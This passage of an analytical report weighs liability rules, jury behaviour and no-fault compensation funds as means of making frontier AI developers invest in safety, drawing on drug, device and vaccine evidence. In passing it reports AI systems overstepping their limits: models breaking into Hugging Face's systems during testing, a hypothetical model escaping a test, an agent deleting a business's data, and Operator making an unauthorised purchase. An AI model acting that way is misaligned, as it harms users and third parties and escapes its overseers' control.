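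Punitive damages preserve some of the incentive to investigate a developer's conduct under strict liability. Suppose a family has a $1 million claim, and an investigation would cost $150,000. Under negligence, the family cannot win without it. Under strict liability, it is worth paying for only if it is expected to add more than $150,000 to the award. If the investigation offers a 1 in 5 chance of $2 million in punitive damages, its expected value is $400,000, so the family investigates. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected value is $100,000, and the family doesn't. Strict liability would therefore tend to leave ordinary carelessness undiscovered, though lawyers would still look for serious misconduct.

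Ramakrishnan takes the information argument seriously but does not think it justifies withholding his malfunction rule from victims. He accepts that the law sometimes denies compensation to avoid suppressing a useful activity. But he thinks it is arguably wrong to make someone with a good claim spend more time and money so that other people can learn from the case, because this forces that person to serve them. He also notes that the first plaintiffs have had plenty of reason to investigate OpenAI. The argument for making victims investigate is weaker still when cases end in confidential settlements, since other people may then learn very little.

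### Models that a company never releases

Product liability generally applies only when a company sells or distributes something. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on public message boards. If the model encourages a stranger's delusions and the stranger attacks his brother, the brother can sue only for negligence, because nobody sold or distributed the model.

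One can infer from this gap that strict liability for released products would make internal use more attractive. Suppose a model would earn $50 million if the developer released it and cause $20 million of harm. If the developer used it only internally, the model would save $35 million in research costs and cause $15 million of harm to outsiders, perhaps by escaping from a test. A careful developer that faces only negligence liability pays for neither harm, so it releases the model. If strict liability covers releases alone, release is worth $30 million and internal use $35 million, so the developer keeps the model internal and the victims receive no compensation. If strict liability covers both, internal use is worth $20 million, so the developer releases the model and pays for the harm.

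This is an inference from incentives, and there is no evidence that any developer has made such a choice because of liability. Public release earns so much that liability is more likely to delay it. Even a delay could matter, because models can do harm before release, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. The institute's catastrophe bill closes this gap by covering development and training as well as release, but only for harm far larger than that intrusion seems to have caused.

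### Do jurors bend the facts to get victims paid?

Some rules that make claims easier to win tie payment to a fault threshold. In many states, a victim who bears half or more of the fault receives nothing. Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole award from any one liable defendant, but some states apply it only to a defendant with most of the fault. If jurors adjusted their findings to get around these thresholds, companies would pay for harm that wasn't mainly their fault, and being careful would protect them less.

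Nguyen and colleagues tested this by asking 199 Americans, recruited online, to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases, which included a faked kidnapping that used a cloned voice and an AI agent that deleted a business's data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that ran the AI system and the system itself. They then divided it again without the AI system, because it cannot legally bear fault. Finally, they learned how the law would convert their percentages into payments, which a calculator showed them as they typed.

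Few participants moved their findings across a threshold. Among those who learned of a threshold rule, 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only proportional rules. With the four rules pooled, findings on the side that favoured the victim rose by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6. No single rule had a clear effect. None of the participants who crossed mentioned the money. One raised the company's share from 10 to 51 percent, exactly the threshold, after assuming, with no basis in the case, that the company had led the user to expect the data would be safe.

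These jurors worked alone on hypothetical cases, with no grieving family present, and many of their starting judgments were far from a threshold. Real jurors might distort the facts more often, but the study gives little support to the fear that they would routinely invent fault to make a rich company pay.

It found more evidence of jurors moving blame in the other direction. About 36 percent of participants blamed the AI system itself in at least one case. When they could no longer do so, they moved some of its share to the victim or the user, rather than all of it to the company, in 71 of 97 judgments. Part of this was the remaining shares growing in proportion, but in 26 judgments the victim or the user gained more than a proportional share. One participant first assigned 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. When the AI system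 could no longer be blamed, the victim's share rose to 25 percent and the company's fell to 30. Under a rule that deducts the victim's share, that change costs the victim another $15,000 on a $100,000 loss.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI. Suppose a company bears 20 percent of the fault for a $100,000 loss, and a user who has no money bears the rest. The victim would collect $100,000 from the company instead of $20,000. This could push the company to take more care than its own part in the harm justifies, or to avoid customers who look risky. The proposal would not help the victims in 23 of the 97 judgments, where the victim alone bore the AI system's share of the blame.

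## Whether liability shrinks safety research or redirects it: evidence from drugs and devices

AI lawsuits are too recent for anyone to have measured how they change research, but economists have measured how injury claims change research at drug and medical device makers, which have faced such claims for decades.

Liability can affect research in three ways, and each would show up differently in the data. Expected damages can make a risky new product unprofitable, so a company may launch fewer products and do less research of every kind. Damages also make safer products more valuable, because safer products lead to fewer claims, so a company may do more research on reducing risk even while it drops other projects. Finally, a supplier whose material goes into someone else's product may stop selling to that industry. Research would then fall among its customers, including those nobody had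 sued, while the supplier's own research continued.

As with GSK's drug trials, liability can change only the research that regulators don't already require. Regulators require less testing from frontier AI developers than from drug companies, so a frontier developer can cut much more of its testing.

### Comparisons across many companies

Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large US companies that spent more on liability insurance in the 1980s also did more research for their size. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, call the correlation strong and read it as a sign that liability promoted innovation on average. But the comparison can't show that liability caused the research, because a company that launches many untried products does a lot of research and probably pays more for insurance too.

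Similarly, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in a 2017 study that patents on medical devices fell in US states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. Their explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want equipment that prevents injuries, which gives companies a reason to invent it.

Lawsuits against the device makers themselves had a different effect. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* finds that, among leading device companies, defendants became less likely to introduce new products, as did other companies selling the same kind of device. The number of new products in other categories did not fall, and neither did the companies' patenting. They seem to have kept inventing while introducing fewer products. An AI developer that did the same would keep building models but release fewer of them, which would protect the public only if the unreleased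 models were well contained.

### Jaw implants and their suppliers

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading US maker of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons liked the implants until they started to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990 because of the many lawsuits that followed. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each joint and had earned a few thousand dollars from it. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

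DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced similar suits over silicone breast implants, stopped in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers and gave the fear of lawsuits as their main reason. (Some vaccine makers had left their own market over lawsuits in the 1980s.)

Galasso and Luo explain these decisions with a small model. A supplier sells the same material to implant makers and to much larger industries. After paying their own development costs, implant makers value a unit of it at anything from 0 to 1. Each unit sold to them also brings the supplier an expected legal cost of *l*, and the supplier earns most by charging

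(1 + *l*) / 2

With no legal cost, the price is 0.5 and half of the implant makers buy. If the legal cost *l* is 0.4, the price is 0.7 and only 30 percent buy. Once *l* reaches 1, no implant maker would pay enough to cover it, so the supplier leaves the implant market. The supplier still has good reason to do research, because nearly all of its revenue comes from other industries.

Galasso and Luo compared US patents on implants with those on other medical devices, all applied for between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had caused the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to other device patents. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This makes it less likely that the decline came from patients losing interest in implants. Patents on polymers,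 the suppliers' own field, showed no significant decline.

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo treat this as an illustration rather than a measurement of the law's effect. They estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't subtract the harm from injuries that some of those devices would have caused. Their patent count also doesn't measure how much of the lost work would have made implants safer.

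A frontier developer that sells access to its model to thousands of small companies is in a position like DuPont's. Galasso and Luo name AI as a natural setting for the same problem, because harm is hard to predict and many customers are start-ups that would go bankrupt rather than pay damages. Suppose a start-up builds a counselling service on a developer's model and goes bankrupt after a patient's death. The family has good reason to sue the developer, which may respond by banning all counselling services from using its model, including the careful ones.

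However, DuPont sold a general-purpose material and told its customers to rely on their own medical judgment. A frontier developer decides how its model behaves and can often see what customers do with it. An exemption like the one from 1998 would suit AI badly because it would protect the company best able to reduce the risk.

### Radiation overdoses and safer scanners

In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans because it had set up a scanner wrongly. Over the next two years *The New York Times* published more than 20 articles on medical radiation. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2019), Galasso and Luo used the scare to study what scanner makers invented next.

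Galasso and Luo divided US patents on radiation-imaging devices into eight technical categories that deal with radiation safety, such as shielding and dose control, and 132 that deal with other features. After 2010, each safety category gained 1.78 more patents a year than the trend in the other categories would suggest, an increase of about 110 percent. When they compared the safety categories with less closely related devices, such as ultrasound machines and implants, the increase was between 36 and 87 percent. Companies also applied to sell about 30 percent more new radiation devices, relative to other equipment, though this estimate is less certain.

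Some of the new features were simple alerts, while others revived a long-shelved method of reconstructing images that needs far less radiation but is slower and gives poorer pictures. The companies whose scanners had been involved developed these features, and so did their competitors.

This is the clearest example of companies redirecting research towards safety, but it is weak evidence about liability, because no liability rule changed in 2009. Patients and doctors became more worried about radiation. Hospitals did fewer high-radiation scans and replaced their scanners sooner, which gave manufacturers a reason to sell safer ones. Fear of lawsuits may have been one of the hospitals' motives, but the study doesn't separate it from the others.

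The same thing could happen in AI when customers fear for themselves or for people in their care. A school that has read about a chatbot encouraging self-harm may pay more for a safer one. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop the same model from attacking a stranger's computers, so liability would have to provide more of the incentive for those safeguards.

The response also depends on whether researchers can find improvements. In Galasso and Luo's theory, total innovation tends to rise after a scare if existing products are much less safe than science allows, and to fall if little improvement is possible. Frontier models are far from perfectly safe, but it is less clear how many of their safety problems researchers already know how to fix.

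### Punitive damages and prescription drugs

A liability rule may also fail to change the behavior of the company it targets. Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (*Unintended Consequences of Products Liability*, 2020) studied how a greater risk of punitive damages affects the use of prescription drugs. Use seemed to rise in states without a cap on non-economic damages, such as awards for pain and suffering, and to fall in states with one.

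The proposed explanation is that drug companies operate nationally while doctors work locally. If one state moves liability from doctors to drug companies, a company has little reason to change its national price. But the state's doctors have less to fear from lawsuits, so they prescribe more. Doctors in a state that already caps damages presumably have less liability to shed.

The study measures the use of drugs, not research, so it is indirect evidence. It suggests that a strict rule in one small state might barely affect how a developer trains its models, but might make local clinics that use them less careful because the clinics expect the developer to pay. A developer would find a rule in California, or in several large states at once, much harder to ignore.

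### The Gilead litigation

None of these studies examines a company's decision about whether to look for a safer version of its own product, but a long-running California case was about that decision. As Justice Joshua Groban (2026) recounts in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Gilead Sciences won approval in October 2001 for an HIV medicine based on a compound called TDF, which helped save many lives but could damage the kidneys and bones. A month later, Gilead applied to begin human tests of a related compound, TAF, which it was studying as a backup. It ran a 14-day trial in which 20 patients took TAF and 10 took TDF.

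In 2004 Gilead announced that it had stopped developing TAF because the compound did not seem different enough from TDF. It resumed the work in 2010, began its first large trial in 2013 and received approval in November 2015, two years before its TDF patent expired.

An estimated 24,000 patients sued, according to Word & Brown's *California’s Highest Court Rules For Gilead In ‘Duty To Innovate’ Case* (2026). They alleged that Gilead knew TAF was safer but shelved it to protect TDF's sales, then brought it back in time to compete with cheap generic versions of TDF. They believed TAF could have gone on sale as early as 2006. Gilead replied that the short trial had shown no meaningful improvement, and that a better drug would have brought in an extra $1 billion between 2008 and 2013. It said it returned to TAF because people with HIV were living long enough for bone loss and declining kidneys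 to become a bigger problem.

The patients argued that a company that has invented a safer drug is negligent if it unreasonably delays selling it. They did not claim that TDF was defective, though people suing over a product normally must. The trial court let the negligence claim proceed, as did the Court of Appeal in January 2024, but the Court of Appeal rejected a separate claim that Gilead had fraudulently concealed what it knew.

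Gilead and its supporters argued that such a duty would punish research into safer drugs, since nobody could have sued Gilead for shelving TAF if it had never tested the compound. The strength of this argument depends on the sums involved. In an invented example, an early trial of a backup drug costs $5 million and is worth $12 million to the company, mostly because its main drug might fail. The backup has a 1 in 4 chance of looking safer than the main drug. If it does, finishing development of the backup would lose the company $20 million, because it would mostly replace sales of the main drug.

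Without a duty, the company runs the trial, gains $7 million on average and shelves the safer drug. If the law makes it finish developing that drug, its average gain falls to $2 million, so it still runs the trial, and patients may get the safer drug. But if finishing would lose the company $40 million, the duty leaves it with an average loss of $3 million, so it doesn't run the trial. Patients are then worse off than with no duty, because there is no backup if the main drug fails.

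The patients said that the fear was overstated because a company would be liable only for an unreasonable delay, and moving money to a more urgent disease, for example, would be reasonable. The industry answered that a jury would judge the decision years later, when everyone knew which drug had turned out better.

On August 3, 2026, the California Supreme Court ruled 6–1 for Gilead and ordered judgment for the company on all claims. Groban wrote for the majority that a company can't reliably know that a drug is safer before large trials, so it can't foresee that a delay will hurt anyone. Fewer than one in eight drugs that enter human trials win approval, and some doctors and patients still prefer TDF. He also accepted the argument that such liability might lead companies to avoid studying backups, hold back a lifesaving drug until they had tested every alternative, or work on small improvements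 instead of diseases that have no treatment. Chief Justice Guerrero agreed with the result but would have ruled for Gilead simply because the patients had not alleged a defect.

Justice Evans, the only dissenter, considered the effect on research too hypothetical to justify an exemption. In 2017 the same court had rejected a similar prediction from the drug company Novartis. Evans also cited a 2013 review, RAND's *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation*, which found that drug lawsuits had substantial benefits and costs but could not determine which were larger. A patent also weakens a company's ordinary reasons to sell something safer, because patients who need the drug cannot buy it from anyone else.

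The majority relied on predictions and did not identify a company that had dropped a backup for fear of being sued. Such a company would have been hard to find, since the majority knew of no court that had held a company liable on this theory. The ruling is therefore better evidence of how judges weigh the danger to research than of the size of that danger.

The ruling may not help AI developers much. According to Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* (2026), the court relied heavily on the fact that the drug TAF had not been through large trials or won approval. Suppose a developer has trained a version of its chatbot that responds better to despairing teenagers, but shelves it because users find it dull. The developer can test that version on thousands of simulated conversations and release it without a regulator's permission, so it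 would have a harder time claiming it could not have known the version was safer.

The families suing OpenAI also claim that ChatGPT itself is defective, which the Gilead patients did not claim about TDF. The ruling does not affect defect claims, and a shelved safer version could help to prove one. That gives a developer a reason not to train a safer version at all, so the worry that liability discourages safety research applies to AI even though Gilead's defence may not.

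### Safety research that benefits rivals

Even a developer that paid for every injury its own models caused would do too little of some kinds of safety research. Weil (2024) concedes this in *The limits of liability*, although he wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI policy. Safety research is a public good, because any number of developers can use the same idea and it is hard to stop them once it is known.

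Suppose a $30 million research programme would find a way to make models more honest, and five developers would each save $10 million in damages by using it. The programme is worth $50 million to them together, but none would pay for it alone. They could split the cost at $6 million each, but each would be tempted to let the others pay. Courts could make the programme worthwhile for a single developer by more than tripling damages, but that would distort its other decisions. A grant of a little over $20 million would achieve the same result with less distortion. Weil suggests prizes and public subsidies, and expects philanthropy to keep playing a part.

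Liability still matters in this example. If developers owed no damages, the method would save them nothing in court, and even a shared programme would have to rely on customers' demand for honest models. The form of liability also matters. Under negligence, if one developer publishes a cheap method, courts may come to expect every developer to use it, including the inventor. That would help the method spread, but it also gives a developer a reason to keep quiet about a method it doesn't want to pay to use.

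### A market model of safety spending

A similar gap can exist between a developer and its customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), Tsoy models one developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice, the agency faces fines or loses reputation. In the main version, the developer owes nothing, but it can charge more for a safer model. Both can pay for safety training. The developer's training suits each agency less well but helps all of them.

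In the model, an agency's accident cost per unit sold is b/nᵝ, where n is the amount of safety-training data, b is how costly accidents are and β is how quickly extra data prevents them. When the agencies do some of the training themselves, the total amount of data each one relies on is

n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of data and A is how strongly an agency's profit depends on its costs. If β is 1, making accidents four times as expensive doubles the amount of data and halves the accident rate. The agency's accident costs still double, because there are half as many accidents and each costs four times as much.

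Higher penalties therefore increase safety spending directly but also reduce profits. The danger is that the agencies stop using AI or the developer leaves the market, which would end the developer's safety spending. Short of that, lower profits do not make the companies in the model cut back on safety. Tsoy finds similar behavior in a version where the developer itself is liable for accidents.

The developer may still invest too little. Suppose safety training would cost it $3 million and save each of five agencies $1 million. If it could recover only half of those savings through higher fees, it would lose $500,000 on the training and so wouldn't do it. The agencies would gain by paying extra together, but each negotiates its own fee. A subsidy could make the training worthwhile for the developer, and the government could recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

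Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce safety rules perfectly and that companies can reliably make AI safer with more training data. The last assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice about cancelled bookings, but poor for an AI that breaks into another company's systems during a test.

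## Compensation funds that pay without proof of fault

Under every liability rule, an injured person has to win a dispute with a company that usually knows more than they do. A no-fault fund removes most of that dispute by paying eligible victims without proof that anyone was careless. The victim sends records of the harm to an administrator, who checks whether the fund covers that kind of harm and, if so, pays for a fixed list of losses, usually medical bills, some lost income and a limited sum for suffering.

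### Who pays, and who can still sue

US employers buy workers' compensation insurance for their staff, and in exchange an injured employee generally can't sue the employer. Vaccine makers pay a tax on each dose, which funds compensation for vaccine injuries. In no-fault car insurance, each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries. Twelve US states use this system, and it still allows lawsuits over severe injuries, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter.

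The oil fund largely preserves deterrence because the polluter still owes the money. When a fund replaces lawsuits, a company no longer expects to pay damages, so its incentive to be careful depends on how the fund sets contributions.

### What a flat levy does to the incentive to be careful

In a hypothetical industry, ten developers each run a chatbot with 10 million users, and each chatbot causes 100 injuries a year that cost $1 million apiece. A fund compensates every victim in full, which costs $1 billion a year, and covers this by charging each developer $10 per user, or $100 million.

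One developer could install a filter for $20 million a year that would prevent 40 of its 100 injuries. The filter would save $40 million, twice what it costs, but the fund spreads that saving over all ten developers, so the one that bought the filter would pay only $4 million less. With a hundred equal developers, it would pay only $400,000 less. Every developer would gain if they all installed filters, but each does better by not installing its own.

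Experience rating means setting a company's levy according to its own record of harm. The fund could base part of each developer's levy on the injuries its chatbot caused and the rest on the industry average.

| Share of levy based on own record | What the filter saves the developer | Does it pay $20 million for the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4 million | No |
| 25% | $13 million | No |
| 50% | $22 million | Yes |
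| 100% | $40 million | Yes |

The developer buys the filter if at least about 44 percent of its levy depends on its own record. Funds seldom base the whole levy on a contributor's record, because the number of injuries in one year is partly luck, especially when the harm is rare, and because the levy would then no longer spread losses.

A per-user levy has some effect on how widely a developer distributes its product, since each new user costs it $10. A fixed annual fee would not have this effect.

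The same reasoning applies to the $2 million safety test described earlier. Under a flat levy shared among many companies, the developer doesn't test, because the test and the likely cost of the fix come to $4 million on average and save it almost nothing. If a share *e* of its levy depends on its own record, it pays on average $20*e* million without the test and $(4 + 5*e*) million with it, so it tests once *e* passes 27 percent. As long as the fund can tell whose model did the harm without the developer's files, the test records can't raise the developer's bill, because victims no longer need them to prove carelessness.

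A flat levy has an advantage for safety research because a developer can report an injury or publish an alarming test without paying more. Experience rating removes some of that advantage.

### The vaccine lawsuits and the 1986 Act

The best-known American fund grew out of a vaccine shortage. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, television programmes linked the DTP vaccine (against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough) to brain damage in children, and parents began to sue. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) recounts that DTP makers faced nine suits between 1978 and 1981 and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of vaccine. Families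 with sound claims also complained that getting compensation was too expensive and difficult.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. A family files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and one of eight judge-like officials called special masters decides it. A table lists 14 injuries and 16 types of vaccine. If a listed injury appears within the listed time after a dose, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Anyone with another injury has to prove causation. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) reports that the fund typically pays the family's lawyers even when the petition fails. The fund caps payments for suffering, and for a death, at $250,000, the same as in 1988.

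The tax was originally a crude form of risk rating, with higher rates for vaccines that Congress expected to cause more injuries. A dose of DTP was taxed at $4.56 and a dose of polio vaccine at 29 cents. In 1997 Congress switched to a flat 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. Under both versions, all makers of the same vaccine paid the same rate, so a company that found a safer way to make its product would not have lowered its tax. KFF reports that the tax raised only $131 million in fiscal 2025, less than the fund earned in interest on its $4.66 billion.

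### Bruesewitz v. Wyeth and the incentive to improve vaccines

The Act lets a family turn down the fund's decision and sue, within limits. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures as a baby in 1992, soon after a dose of Lederle's DTP vaccine. By the time her parents filed a petition in 1995, the government had removed her seizure disorder from the Act's injury table, so they had to prove that the vaccine caused it, and failed. They then sued Wyeth, which had taken over Lederle's business, arguing that a safer design would have prevented her injury.

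The Act bars suits over side effects that were "unavoidable" in a vaccine that was properly made and carried proper warnings. The parents argued that a side effect is avoidable if a better design would have prevented it. The Court disagreed, six to two. The ABA Journal's *Vaccine Design Defect Claims in State Courts Are Pre-Empted by Federal Law* explains that Scalia read the law to mean that any side effect remaining after proper manufacture and warnings is unavoidable, even if it results from the design. He saw the Act as a bargain in which makers pay for the fund and in return avoid expensive litigation. He reasoned that taxing them while still allowing design suits would hardly have brought them back into the market.

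Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, wrote that the decision left "a regulatory vacuum" because nobody would make manufacturers keep up with scientific advances, according to Courthouse News. The majority answered that federal agencies are responsible for improving vaccine design. But it also accepted that the Food and Drug Administration doesn't regulate design defects, according to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*.

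The trial judge had been more hopeful about immunity. According to a Harvard Law Review comment, *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), he thought that Congress meant to provide "an umbrella under which manufacturers would improve the safety of their products". This view has some merit, because under immunity a safer new design no longer helps plaintiffs attack the old one.

Vaccines kept improving after 1986. Acellular vaccines, which cause fewer reactions, replaced the old whooping-cough vaccine for American infants in the 1990s, and by 2000 an injected polio vaccine had replaced the oral one, which in rare cases caused polio. But this history doesn't settle the matter, because it was not yet clear that the Act barred suits over vaccine design, and government recommendations drove much of the change, since few doctors keep giving a vaccine that officials advise against. The agencies' own record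 was poor. The Act called for a task force to promote safer childhood vaccines, but when the Department of Health and Human Services revived it in August 2025, the department disclosed that the task force had not existed since 1998.

### Changes to the vaccine fund in 2025 and 2026

The payments and the liability shield both depend on the table, so whoever controls it controls a good deal of money. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before becoming health secretary, said in July 2025 that he would "fix" the fund. By that October he had named no concrete steps, according to *The Straight Shot* (2025), a newsletter from the consumer group CSPI.

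In January 2026 the government stopped recommending six vaccines for all children. A federal court suspended the new schedule in March, and the government appealed. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) found in May that the health department had not changed the Vaccine Injury Table, and that the law doesn't explicitly allow the secretary to remove a vaccine from it. But Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had said that doctors who depart from the official schedule lose their protection from lawsuits.

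The fund also faces pressure to pay more people. Advocates linked to Kennedy want to add as many as 300 conditions to the table, KFF reports, and critics fear that listing a common condition such as autism, which vaccines do not cause, could bankrupt the fund. In October 2026 the department opened a clinic for people who report health problems after vaccination and proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*.

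### The COVID-19 scheme

COVID-19 vaccines fall under a separate scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 2005 for emergencies. It is an example of a fund that replaces lawsuits but rarely pays. The figures below come from two sources published by HRSA, which runs both schemes: *Data & Statistics* (2026) and *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

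| | Routine vaccines, to August 1, 2026 | COVID-19 products, to June 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Vaccine makers, through the tax | Taxpayers |
| Who decides | Special masters in a federal court | Department staff |
| Claimant's lawyer | The fund pays | The claimant pays |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 7,407 |
| Found eligible | 13,310 (50%) | 109 (1.5%) |
| Awaiting a decision | About 3,400 | 6,745 |
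| Waiting time | 2 to 3 years on average | No published average |

In fiscal 2025 the routine fund compensated 80 percent of the petitions it decided, compared with 50 percent overall. The overall rate is lower partly because it includes more than 4,300 dismissals in 2011 and 2012, mostly of petitions over autism, which the court had examined together and found to have no basis. About 60 percent of all compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

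The COVID-19 scheme issued three-quarters of its denials because the claimant had missed the one-year deadline or had not sent the records. Of the claims it judged on medical grounds, about 7 percent succeeded. Only 60 people had received any money. Between March and June 2026 the scheme decided about 580 claims of all kinds, and at that pace it would need nearly three more years to clear the backlog.

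Most people the scheme turns down can't sue either. The government wanted companies to make emergency products quickly, without fear of lawsuits. That may have been very useful in 2020, but the law left injured people with no damages and little compensation. The department planned to propose a table of presumed COVID-19 injuries in November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. A table would help people with listed conditions, but not those who missed the deadline, unless the rule reopens it.

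### Evidence from workplaces and roads

Researchers can't use vaccines to measure how no-fault payment affects safety, because they can't observe the vaccines that makers would have designed under the threat of lawsuits. Economists have better data on deaths at work and on the road, but they found opposite effects in the two settings.

Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, used differences between states in the benefits employers must fund to estimate that US workplace deaths would be as much as a third higher without the incentives that workers' compensation creates. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared states between 1970 and 1998 and found that no-fault car insurance raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent. However, David Loughran's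 2001 study for RAND detected no effect on accidents.

The most likely explanation is that workers' compensation raised costs for the people who control the risk, while no-fault car insurance lowered them. Before workers' compensation, injured workers seldom won in court, because an employer could argue that they had accepted the danger or were partly to blame. Workers' compensation made employers pay for nearly every injury and charged larger employers according to their own injury records. Under no-fault car insurance, a careless driver's insurer no longer paid for the other person's minor injuries.

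Two older studies fit this reading. John Ruser found in 1985 that when states raised workers' benefits, reported injuries rose less at large firms, whose premiums depend more on their own injury records. Price Fishback found in 1987 that coal mine deaths rose after states adopted workers' compensation. Miners worked with little supervision and earned more by hurrying, so they controlled much of the risk, and the reform had made injuries less costly to them.

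An AI fund's effect would therefore depend on what developers pay now. If victims with a $1 million loss win 30 percent of the time, a developer expects to pay $300,000 per victim. A fully rated fund that paid every victim $500,000 would compensate more people and deter more. At $250,000, the vaccine fund's cap for a death, it would still compensate more people but deter less. If the families suing OpenAI start to win regularly, replacing their lawsuits with a fund will look much worse for safety than it does today.

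### Ordinary insurance as the alternative

Like a compensation fund, health insurance pays people without a lawsuit, and most Americans already have it. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argued that liability for widely sold products often isn't worth its cost, because regulation and customers' reactions to bad publicity already push companies towards safety, and ordinary insurance compensates many victims more cheaply. By their estimate, legal and administrative costs use up at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive.

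The vaccine fund is cheaper than that. According to HRSA's figures, over its life it has spent about 13 cents on claimants' lawyers for each dollar paid to claimants, not counting the cost of the court and the government's own lawyers. The annual figure has risen as typical awards have shrunk, and it was 45 cents in fiscal 2025.

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They argued that Polinsky and Shavell undervalued the safety that lawsuits produce and overestimated how well ordinary insurance covers victims, since many have no insurance for lost earnings and some have none at all. They also objected to treating damages as just another form of insurance, because product liability lets people wronged by a company hold it to account.

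Polinsky and Shavell's case is weaker for frontier AI than for products such as bicycles. Chatbots are lightly regulated, and bad publicity does little to protect a stranger from a criminal who uses someone else's model. Health insurance also pays very little to parents whose child has died.

Their point about cost is harder to dismiss, and the law professor Mark Geistfeld has extended it to AI. The abstract of his *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that strict liability would make people pay twice to insure against the same injuries, once through their own policies and again through higher prices, because companies would pass on the cost of their liability insurance.

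In a hypothetical example, a chatbot causes $10 of harm per user each year, and getting that $10 to victims costs $12 through ordinary insurance or $20 through lawsuits. Even if users could drop their ordinary cover, strict liability would have to prevent more than 40 percent of the injuries to save them money. In practice they would keep paying for both, so it would have to prevent more. This duplication is smaller where a health insurer can recover its payments from the damages, although the legal costs remain. A fund can avoid most of the duplication by paying only for what other insurance doesn't cover, as the COVID-19 scheme does for medical bills.

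### Proposals for AI funds

Haykel calls his version of a no-fault fund "the net". It would pay set amounts for different kinds of loss caused by AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf with little supervision. A victim would not have to work out which company in a long chain of developers and resellers was to blame, or pay an expert to explain how the system failed.

Haykel acknowledges that nobody has the loss data to set contributions, and that the safest developers may leave if membership is voluntary. Suppose three developers' products cause $2 million, $10 million and $18 million of harm a year. An equal levy would be $10 million each, so the safest developer would save money by leaving and paying its own claims. The levy for the other two would then rise to $14 million, the middle one would leave, and only the most dangerous would remain. Compulsory membership solves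 this, and so does full experience rating. Haykel also expects companies in a collective fund to spend too little on safety research, as we would expect from the filter example.

He proposes a national programme for reporting AI incidents, pilot funds in narrow areas such as financial agents, and hybrids that keep lawsuits for severe harm or recover money from the responsible company afterwards. Recovering the money afterwards seems the most promising option for harm caused by a frontier developer. The victim gets paid early, and an agency then pursues the developer. The agency has subpoena powers and is better placed than a family to read test logs. But the developer's records can then be used against it again, so the harder the agency tries to recover the money, the more reason the developer has not to test.

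Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks whether public money should back such a fund. Vaccination also protects unvaccinated people, which helps justify public support for its risks, while many AI products mainly benefit their makers and users. This difference is a reason to make the industry pay for a fund, but it doesn't count against having one.

### Which AI harms a fund could define

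The vaccine injury table works because each listed injury has a name, must appear within a set time, and follows a recorded dose, but few AI harms have all three features.

Unauthorised purchases by AI agents come closest to suiting a no-fault fund, because the bank statement proves the loss and the log records what the user asked for. Haykel recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite OpenAI's safeguards against such purchases. Haykel suggests a pilot fund for losses of this kind above a minimum size. But victims need a fund least in these cases, because a payment company can often reverse the charge.

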